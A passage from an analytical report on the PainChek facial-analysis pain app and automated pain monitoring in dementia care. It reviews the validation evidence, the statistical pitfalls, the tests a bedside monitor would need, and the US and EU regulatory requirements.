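The face can contribute at most nine points, so it can never indicate more than mild pain on its own. Someone who shows six of the nine movements but has no points from the checklist gets a result of "no pain." The checklist can indicate mild pain without any points from the face. A resident who is withdrawn and confused, rests for long periods, has altered sleep and routines, and has both a painful injury and a painful medical condition gets seven points, which counts as mild pain, even if their face is completely still. The injury and the medical condition are reasons to expect pain,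 and dementia alone could explain most of the other items.

### How much the face scan contributes

Two studies report average scores for the face part of the app. Atee, Hoti and colleagues (2018), in *A novel pain assessment tool incorporating automated facial analysis*, tested the app on ten residents of a dementia care home in Perth, Australia. Atee, Hoti and colleagues (2022), in *Faces of Pain in Dementia*, analyzed 22,194 routine assessments of 3,144 people.

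| Assessments | Average face points | Average total | Face share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten residents at rest | 1.7 | 4.0 | 43% |
| Ten residents after movement | 2.5 | 7.3 | 34% |
| Routine use | 1.16 | 5.0 | 23% |

In routine use, staff supplied more than three-quarters of the average score. In the Perth study, the total score rose by 3.3 points after movement, and the face accounted for 0.8 points of that rise.

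Facial scores and checklist scores were also only loosely related. In the routine data, each extra facial movement went with 0.23 more points on the other 33 items. At that rate, a person showing all nine movements would have about two more checklist points than a person showing none. The face may provide information that staff miss, or the app may often detect movements that have little to do with pain. The routine data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody in them could rate their own pain.

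Atee and colleagues conclude that the results confirm the usefulness of automated facial analysis, but some of their evidence is circular. Total scores were higher when a given action unit was present, which is partly inevitable because each action unit adds a point to the total. For cheek raising (AU6), the average total was 6.5 with the movement and 4.4 without it, but the difference shrank from 2.1 points to 0.4 when they left out all the face points. A larger difference remained for horizontal mouth stretching (AU20), with 6.6 checklist points when it was present and 3.7 when it was absent. PainChek supplied the data, and three of the four authors co-invented the tool and hold shares in the company.

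The only test of the face part alone against self-report was presented at a conference in 2015 but is otherwise unpublished. Atee and colleagues summarize it in their 2018 paper. The participants were 43 people with chronic pain and no cognitive impairment, and their average age was 54. A face score of 3 or more identified people who reported high pain on any of three rating scales with 95.7% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Those percentages correspond to missing one of the 23 people who reported high pain and wrongly flagging one of the 20 who did not.

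That result would be remarkable, because about a tenth of the shoulder patients Kunz and colleagues studied showed no visible response to pain, and the link between behavior and self-report is usually weak. It is unclear from the summary whether the researchers chose the cutoff of 3 before seeing the data. If they picked it because it worked best on these 43 people, it would probably do worse on others. Good results in middle-aged people without dementia also wouldn't show that the scan works on the app's users, especially since other detectors make more mistakes on older faces. None of these PainChek papers reports how often the app's action units match those of a human coder.

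### Agreement between users

In the Perth study, pairs of staff members assessed the same resident within two or three minutes of each other, using separate devices. At rest, both chose the same pain category on all 19 occasions, but this is limited evidence of reliability because the category was "no pain" on 17 of them. After movement, they chose the same category on 13 of 19 occasions, with a kappa of 0.59. PainChek Ltd sponsored the study, with additional support from the Australian government and a dementia charity, and three of the four authors held shares in the company.

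Automation can raise agreement between two users without making the score more accurate, because any error the app makes in scoring a face will probably be the same for both.

The most informative study of agreement, *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025), tested the app on 63 people with dementia in two hospitals. Two researchers used PainChek on the same patient at the same time. The abstract reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.714 at rest and 0.817 after movement, but a table in the paper shows that these figures are correlations between total scores. Kappa for the pain categories was only 0.150 at rest and 0.420 after movement.

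Kappa tends to be low when nearly everyone falls into one category, and 86% of the ratings at rest were "no pain." The researchers therefore also calculated a statistic that is less sensitive to this imbalance, which was 0.764 at rest. The low kappa is still a concern because the raters agreed on 78% of patients at rest, and would have agreed on about 75% if they had assigned the categories at random in the same proportions. The study provides little evidence that two users will identify the same resting patients as being in pain.

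Six of the checklist items require knowledge of the patient's behavior over the past week, which hospital staff may not have. When these items were excluded, the correlation between raters' scores for patients at rest rose from 0.714 to 0.779.

### Agreement with older scales

PainChek's developers chose the score cutoffs that best matched the categories of the Abbey Pain Scale, an observational scale for people with dementia. Most validation studies compare the app with the same scale.

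*Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021) reports 302 paired assessments of 22 people in one care home. A nurse used the Abbey scale while a researcher used PainChek, and neither saw the other's result. The scores correlated at 0.82. The paper also reports an "inter-rater" kappa of 0.72, but this measures agreement between the two tools rather than between two PainChek users. Two of the tool's inventors co-wrote the paper.

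*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 103 nursing-home residents in the United States. Agreement between PainChek and Abbey was 92.7% for no pain, 69.1% for mild pain, 75% for moderate pain and 83.3% for severe pain. PainChek scores were more repeatable than Abbey scores (ICC 0.73 versus 0.59). The predictive value for severe pain was only 38.3%, which Mak and colleagues attribute to the small number of severe cases. Two of the five authors work for PainChek.

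Two tools can correlate highly and still find different numbers of people in pain. In the London study, PainChek and Abbey scores at rest correlated at 0.76, but the Abbey scale indicated some level of pain in 43% of patients, while only 14% of PainChek ratings did so. PAINAD, the third scale in the study, indicated pain in 40%. A ward that switched from the Abbey scale to PainChek would seem to have far fewer patients in pain. Without self-report, nobody can tell which figure is more accurate.

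### Shared content and shared mistakes

The larger problem with these comparisons is that the scales ask about many of the same things.

| PainChek | Abbey scale | PAINAD |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Facial expression | Facial expression |
| Voice | Vocalization | Negative vocalization |
| Movement | Change in body language | Body language |
| Behavior and activity | Behavioral change | No close match |
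| Body | Physiological and physical change | Breathing |

Sampson and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect PainChek and the Abbey scale to agree, because the two are based on similar ideas. A resident who is frightened of being moved may grimace, cry out and push the carer away. Both scales will then give a high score even if the resident is not in pain, so they can agree and both be wrong.

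A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let each scale's score be the sum of three unrelated parts:

score = pain + other distress + error

Correlations of about 0.8, like those in the PainChek studies, are possible even when both scales are fairly weak measures of pain. Suppose that, across residents, pain has a variance of 1, other distress has a variance of 3, and each scale's own error has a variance of 1. Each score then has a total variance of 5, of which the two scales share 4, so they correlate at 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. Each scale's correlation with pain is only 1 ÷ √5 = 0.45. These variances are invented, and the real ones could be much more favorable.

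Having the same person complete both scales further inflates the correlation between them. In the London study, one researcher completed PainChek, PAINAD and the Abbey scale for each patient. If half of the error variance in the model came from that person's general impression of the patient, the correlation between the scales would rise to 0.90, while their correlation with pain would stay at 0.45. Babicova and colleagues and Mak and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each tool to a different rater, but this couldn't remove the content the tools share.

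In the London data, PainChek scores may partly reflect distress other than pain. Scores at rest correlated at 0.53 with PAINAD, a pain scale, and slightly more strongly (−0.56) with a scale of general physical comfort on which higher scores mean fewer symptoms. Some correlation with comfort is expected because pain is uncomfortable, but a tool that tracked pain specifically should correlate more strongly with a pain scale than with a measure that includes problems like shortness of breath.

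It is also hard to attribute PainChek's results to the face scan, because most of the points come from the checklist, which assesses many of the same things as the Abbey scale. The app might correlate with that scale almost as well without the face scan. Researchers could check this by removing the face points and recalculating the correlation. Sampson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the six items about the past week, but they did not repeat it without the face points.

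The Abbey scale and PAINAD are defensible criteria for these studies because people with advanced dementia can't provide the usual one, self-report, and many institutions already use these scales. Agreement with them is reasonable evidence that PainChek could replace a paper scale. Testing the claim that it measures pain more objectively would require a criterion that doesn't depend on watching the same behavior. Evidence that the app benefits patients would also help, but when Babicova and colleagues wrote in 2021, no published study had examined whether using it improved clinical outcomes.

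### Where regulators allow it

Sampson and colleagues report that PainChek has regulatory clearance in Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and carries the European CE mark. They describe it as a Class 1 device in Australia and Europe, the category for low-risk products.

On October 6, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an order placing PainChek Adult in Class II, which covers devices of moderate risk. It corrected the order's regulation number on October 15. The order created a category called "pain assessment software in non-communicative adults." But Innolitics' *Pain Assessment Software In Non-Communicative Adults*, which reproduces the regulatory description, limits the permitted use to nonverbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. This excludes hospital patients like those in the London study. The app is available only by prescription,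 and health professionals are meant to use it alongside other evidence, not as a stand-alone diagnostic tool.

The FDA based its decision on a nursing-home validation study, according to Gray's *PainChek® secures FDA De Novo Clearance with clinical management from Donawa Lifescience*, an announcement from the company that managed the clinical work. This appears to be the study that Mak and colleagues report. If so, the main clinical evidence behind the US authorization shows that the whole app, including its checklist, agrees with the Abbey scale.

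## Evidence needed before use in patient monitoring

PainChek gives a result only when someone opens the app and scans a face. A bedside monitor would score the face all day, mostly with nobody watching. Its scores could prompt a nurse to check on a patient, show whether one patient's pain is rising or falling, or guide the dose of a painkiller.

These uses need different evidence. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a joint publication of three American professional associations, call for validating each use separately.

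| Use | Most harmful errors | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a nurse to check | Missed pain, or so many false alarms that nurses stop responding | Missed episodes and false alarms per day on real wards |
| Tracking one patient | A change in the score without a change in pain | Repeatability, and a fall in the score after pain relief |
| Adjusting a dose | Too much or too little of a potentially dangerous drug | All of the above, accuracy in points, and a trial of patient outcomes |

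Errors in the pain estimate are least likely to cause harm when it only prompts a nurse to check on the patient, because the nurse examines the patient before acting. The risk is greatest when the estimate guides dosing. A patient who is drowsy from too much opioid may have a still face, so a low score could reflect either good pain relief or an overdose.

Starting with the cheaper tests makes sense, because a score that changes when the patient hasn't changed is no use for any of these purposes.

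### Repeatable scores

For a system trained on coded faces, testing should start with whether the coders agree. At least two of them should independently grade the same frames, taken from the kind of patient the system is meant for. The team should report an ICC for absolute agreement on each graded action unit, and kappa for eye closure. COSMIN, an international set of standards for judging health measures, treats an ICC of 0.70 or more as sufficient. A lower figure for any movement that can set off an alarm would count against the system, as would one coder consistently grading higher than another. An average over all action units could hide poor agreement on eyelid tightening (AU7), which is often a patient's main response to pain.

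The next study would film each patient twice, a few minutes apart, with no treatment or change of position in between. Scores that often cross the alarm cutoff between the two recordings would count against the system.

PainChek's support page, *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, includes retest results from the company's US trial in five nursing homes. The ICC of 0.73 is above the COSMIN threshold, but the two assessments put the resident in the same pain category only 66.7% of the time. The second assessment matched the first in 82% of cases first rated as no pain, 56% of those rated mild, 53% of those rated moderate and 25% of those rated severe, although few residents were in the severe category. Real changes in pain may explain some of the differences. Even so, a change from "severe" to "moderate" would give a nurse little reason to conclude that a treatment had worked.

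Nurses also need to know how many points of change to ignore. Researchers can calculate this from the same retest recordings:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − ICC)

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The smallest detectable change is the difference between two scores that random error alone would exceed only 5% of the time. It equals 1.96 × √2 × the standard error of measurement, where the √2 accounts for error in both scores. If patients' peak PSPI scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the retest ICC is 0.85, the standard error is 1.16 points and the smallest detectable change is 3.2 points, so a fall from 6 to 3 could be random error. A measure fails COSMIN's criterion for measurement error if its smallest detectable change is larger than the smallest change that matters to patients.

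Agreement with another pain measure should also be reported in points. The usual method is a Bland-Altman plot, which shows the difference between two measures against their average. PainChek made such plots for its app and the Abbey scale, but used standardized scores. Standardizing normally sets each tool's average to zero, which removes any overall tendency of one tool to score higher than the other. That tendency matters in practice. In the London hospital study, about three times as many resting patients were rated as having pain on the Abbey scale as on PainChek.

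### Pain, fear and effort

A monitor has to distinguish pain from other causes of a tense face. Researchers could film the same patients during a painful movement and during painless situations that are frightening, disgusting or tiring. A nursing-home resident, for example, might watch a lifting hoist approach, smell something unpleasant and squeeze a grip meter. If the system raised alarms about as often in the painless situations as in the painful one, it would be detecting distress or effort in general.

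Some evidence suggests that software can distinguish pain from emotions such as fear. Prkachin and Hammal describe a program by Hammal and Kunz that chose between pain, six basic emotions and a neutral face and was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But the emotions were posed, and a posed look of fear is easier to recognize than the mixture of fear and pain in a confused patient. Prkachin and Hammal also describe EmoPain, a collection of recordings of 22 adults with back pain who rated both their pain and their anxiety. A team could use data like these to check whether a facial score still tracks pain among people with the same level of anxiety.

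### A fall after pain relief

If the score measures pain, effective pain treatment should lower the score. A study could randomly assign patients who can rate their pain to receive a painkiller immediately or after a short delay, and film both groups over the same period. If the score fell no more in the treated group than in the waiting group, that would be evidence against the score's validity.

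Sedation complicates this test because many strong painkillers also make people drowsy, and drowsy people move their faces less. A nerve block avoids this problem because it numbs one part of the body and leaves the patient alert. If the score fell after an opioid but not after an equally effective nerve block, it would be measuring drowsiness. The alcohol experiment shows why this matters, since drinking changed people's facial expressions without significantly changing the pain they reported.

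### Different patients and new hospitals

A system can perform well on average but fail in one group, so developers should report missed pain and false alarms separately by age, sex, skin color and diagnosis, using the same alarm cutoff for everyone. Clearly worse performance in one group would count against using the system in that group.

Such comparisons need more people than most studies have. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 62 patients in pain in each group (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1²). PainChek reports that age, gender, race and ethnicity did not affect its results, but the trial's analysis included only 103 residents, who were less diverse than the US population. Some subgroups were probably too small to reveal a moderate difference. The trial also excluded anyone who could not fully move their face, such as people with a palsy,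 so it did not test the app's accuracy for them.

To test a system at new sites, researchers should keep the program and its cutoff unchanged and run it in several hospitals that had no part in its development. A large drop in accuracy would count against the system. Requiring each hospital to code its own videos first would also count against it, because automation was meant to replace that coding.

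Small training sets make such a fall more likely. Prkachin and Hammal cite research in which action-unit detectors stopped improving once the training data included about 60 people. The public release of the UNBC-McMaster archive includes only 25. Even footage of 60 people from one clinic would not cover the different beds, lighting and breathing tubes in another.

### Effect on care

A monitor could pass all these tests and still not help patients, for example because nurses ignore it. A trial could randomly assign whole wards to the monitor or to usual care. It should measure how long patients wait for treatment, how much pain they report (if they can report it), how much medication they receive, and harms such as oversedation and falls. If patients on the monitored wards received more opioids without having less pain, that would be a strong reason not to use the monitor.

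A trial could also show a benefit that did not come from the facial score. Nurses who receive dozens of extra prompts a day will visit patients more often, which might improve care even if the prompts came at random. A third group of wards with randomly timed prompts would show whether the facial score added anything.

Each stage of this work has a reporting guideline to help readers see exactly what a team did. TRIPOD+AI covers developing and testing prediction models, DECIDE-AI covers early use in live care, and CONSORT-AI covers randomized trials.

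### One day of alarms

A monitor with good accuracy figures can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it makes one decision for every five minutes of video, or 288 a day, and the patient is in pain during 5% of these windows. If its sensitivity is 80% (it raises an alarm in 80% of painful windows) and its specificity is 90% (it stays silent in 90% of pain-free windows), it will raise about 27 false alarms a day and about 12 correct ones.

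- Painful windows: 288 × 0.05 = 14.4
- Painful windows caught: 14.4 × 0.80 = 11.5
- Painful windows missed: 14.4 × 0.20 = 2.9
- False alarms: 273.6 × 0.10 = 27.4
- Share of alarms that are right: 11.5 ÷ (11.5 + 27.4) = 30%

For each patient, the monitor detects about 12 painful windows a day, misses about 3 and raises about 27 false alarms. It sounds an alarm every 37 minutes on average, and about seven in ten alarms are false. Staff caring for five such patients would get about 137 false alarms a day.

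The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common pain is. If the patient were in pain for 20% of the day, as might happen after surgery, 67% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A percentage measured on a surgical ward therefore doesn't apply to a nursing home where pain is rarer.

The calculation also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If the 14 painful windows form two episodes of seven windows each, and the monitor misses each window independently with a probability of 20%, it will almost never miss a whole episode. But misses are unlikely to be independent, because some people's faces barely respond to pain. A sensitivity of 80% could mean that the monitor detects most of each patient's painful windows, or that it detects all of them in four patients and none in a fifth. Developers should report how many episodes and how many patients the system missed completely.

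### How the coders' thresholds change the alarms

The coders who graded the training videos also affect these numbers. The table assumes that the monitor raises an alarm at a fixed PSPI score and that its scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both painful and pain-free windows. It shows what would happen if the model had learned a habit from the coders that shifted every score by one point and nobody adjusted the alarm cutoff.

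| Coders' scores | Painful windows caught | Painful windows missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point lower | 9 | 5 | 10 | 47% |
| As in the example | 12 | 3 | 27 | 30% |
| One point higher | 13 | 1 | 59 | 18% |

One point either way changes the number of false alarms from 10 to 59. (Real PSPI scores pile up at 0 and a coder's habit rarely adds the same amount to every frame, so the exact figures would differ.)

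The area under the ROC curve would be 0.93 in all three rows, because a constant shift doesn't change which windows score higher than others. A developer who reported only that area would not notice that the false alarms had doubled. A hospital could correct a constant shift by moving the cutoff, but it can detect the shift only with a measure of pain that doesn't come from the same coders.

### When staff read a low score as no pain

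False alarms are a nuisance, but missed episodes of pain are harder to notice because they trigger no alarm. Staff who see a low pain estimate may also be reassured and check the patient less closely than they otherwise would.

In the alarm example, 98.8% of the windows without an alarm are truly pain-free. This sounds excellent, but 95% of all windows were pain-free to begin with. Now take a patient with a broken hip whom the nurse thinks has a 50% chance of being in pain. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the chance of pain after a silent window is

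(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 18%

When the monitor gives no alert, the chance that the patient is in pain is still nearly one in five, which is too high to skip an examination. If the patient's face doesn't react to pain, the lack of an alert provides almost no information, and the chance stays close to 50%.

Prkachin and Hammal warn against taking a blank face to mean that a patient has no pain. They cite a description of the pain face as a "late signaling system," meaning that people tend to show pain only once it is significant. A visible expression therefore deserves to be taken seriously.

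Several safeguards could reduce the risk, and the simplest is to ask the patient first. In a note to its definition of pain, the International Association for the Study of Pain says that people's reports of pain should be respected, so a low facial score should never take precedence over a patient's report of pain. Many people with mild dementia can still answer a simple question about pain.

The monitor should report "unable to assess," not 0, when it can't score a face, for example because of a mask, a breathing tube, a turned head or facial palsy. Staff need to see how often this happens, since at least one program missed faces more often when they showed pain.

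Another safeguard is to state the uncertainty. PainChek tells users that it is uncertain how well the app assesses severe pain, because the trial included so few severe cases. A monitor could also show a range with every score, such as "PSPI 3, likely between 1 and 5." That range would cover only errors in reading the face, not the chance that the patient has pain the face doesn't show.

Finally, a person should confirm the automated estimate before anyone treats the patient. In a Canadian health technology report, Brett and Severn explain that recognizing pain behaviors in adults with cognitive impairment takes both clinical judgment and familiarity with the person. They report a recommendation to involve a relative or caregiver, who may know, for example, that the patient usually frowns when the television is on.

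Confirming each alarm works well against false alarms but not against missed pain, which triggers no alarm. Wards would therefore have to keep their scheduled pain checks, including for patients whose scores are always low.

### The case for using it now

Waiting for all this evidence also has a drawback, because unaided staff miss pain too. Prkachin and Hammal cite a substantial literature in which observers underestimate the pain shown in people's behavior. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* adds that pain is often episodic or fluctuating, so short observations can miss it and only constant monitoring would prevent this.

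If a nurse checks a patient every four hours and each check covers one five-minute window, the nurse sees six of the day's 288 windows. With pain in 5% of windows, six randomly timed checks would coincide with a painful one about once every three days, whereas the monitor in the alarm example catches 12 a day. This comparison understates what nurses detect, because they time their checks around events likely to hurt and can ask about the hours in between, but it shows why even a mediocre monitor might be useful.

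The case for using automated pain estimates is strongest when they prompt checks in addition to the routine ones. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary visit, and a miss leaves the patient no worse off than before, provided that staff do not take the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is not in pain. The case is much weaker for using the estimates to replace checks or adjust doses. A model trained on observers' ratings would also tend to underestimate pain, because observers do.

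Even the paper that argues for constant monitoring concludes that current software is semiautomatic at best and that human observers still need to check its output. Its evidence was a 2022 test of one program, and detectors have changed since. Human checks are still needed, though, because later tests also found large drops in accuracy on new datasets.

### US requirements

The FDA's October 2025 order for PainChek Adult also sets the rules for similar products. The agency identified two main risks: a falsely high result could lead to inappropriate treatment, and a falsely low one could leave pain untreated. To address them, makers must

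- test the device on the intended patients, under realistic conditions, for accuracy against "a relevant clinical reference standard" and for test-retest reliability
- document the software, including its algorithm, inputs and outputs
- show that users can operate the device and interpret its results from the instructions alone
- describe the people in the training data and in the clinical tests, and list groups for whom the device may not work or has no validation
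- state on the label that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool.

Makers of similar devices must also notify the FDA before selling them and show that each device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

These rules cover several of the tests described above, but they do not require a comparison with self-report, reliability figures for each action unit, a test of whether the system can distinguish pain from fear or effort, or a trial of the effect on care.

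Deciding whether a trial succeeded involves some judgment. In its US trial, PainChek had set a target for agreement with the Abbey scale in each pain category. For no pain and mild pain, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed the target. The result for mild pain fell short, with a lower limit of 62.0% against a target of 73%. For moderate and severe pain, only the estimate itself had to exceed 73%. Both passed, but their lower limits were 65.4% and 66.7%, so they would have failed the stricter rule. The FDA authorized the app anyway, with the uncertainty disclosed to users.

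A second category covers monitors for patients under general anesthesia. The FDA created it in February 2023, when it authorized a device called the PMD-200, and added it to the federal regulations in June 2026 (FDA, 2026). These monitors analyze physiological signals, not the face, and help clinicians tailor painkillers to the patient's response. The requirements are closer to what a bedside camera would need. Makers must test machine-learning algorithms on data separate from the training data, show how the device handles noisy or missing signals, and evaluate which types of pain it covers. They must also warn about conditions and treatments that could mask pain. The FDA does not intend even these monitors to direct decisions by themselves.

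The FDA category for PainChek is for software that combines several kinds of information about pain in conscious adults, and the other category is for patients under anesthesia. A camera that continuously scored only the face might not fit either one, so its maker might need to ask the FDA for a new classification.

### European requirements

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "emotion recognition systems" and bans them from workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Pain software is outside the definition because the Act's recital 18 excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*).

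Pain and emotion are harder to separate than the recital suggests. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as both a sensory and an emotional experience, and some of the movements in PSPI may track its unpleasantness more than its intensity. The European Commission's *Recital 44* gives the Act's reasons for doubting emotion recognition, including that expressions vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. Much of this also applies to facial expressions of pain. If a monitor also reported anger or disgust to help staff rule out other causes of a grimace, that function could count as emotion recognition.

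Pain software can still be high-risk under the Act as a medical device if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Makers can certify most Class I devices themselves, and Sampson and colleagues list PainChek as Class I in Europe. However, the current device rules put most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher class. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use representative data, keep records, state the system's accuracy and make human oversight possible.

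These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*), postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for emotion recognition, they begin on December 2, 2027. Until August 2028, a pain monitor sold in the EU mainly has to meet the ordinary device rules, which already require clinical evidence that it works as intended.

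As things stand, the AI Act's requirements will apply directly to these products, and a single procedure will check compliance with both the Act and the device rules, according to Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices. This arrangement may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where it would apply "only to a limited extent," according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The European Parliament plans to vote in December 2026 on the wider simplification of the device rules that includes this proposal (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).
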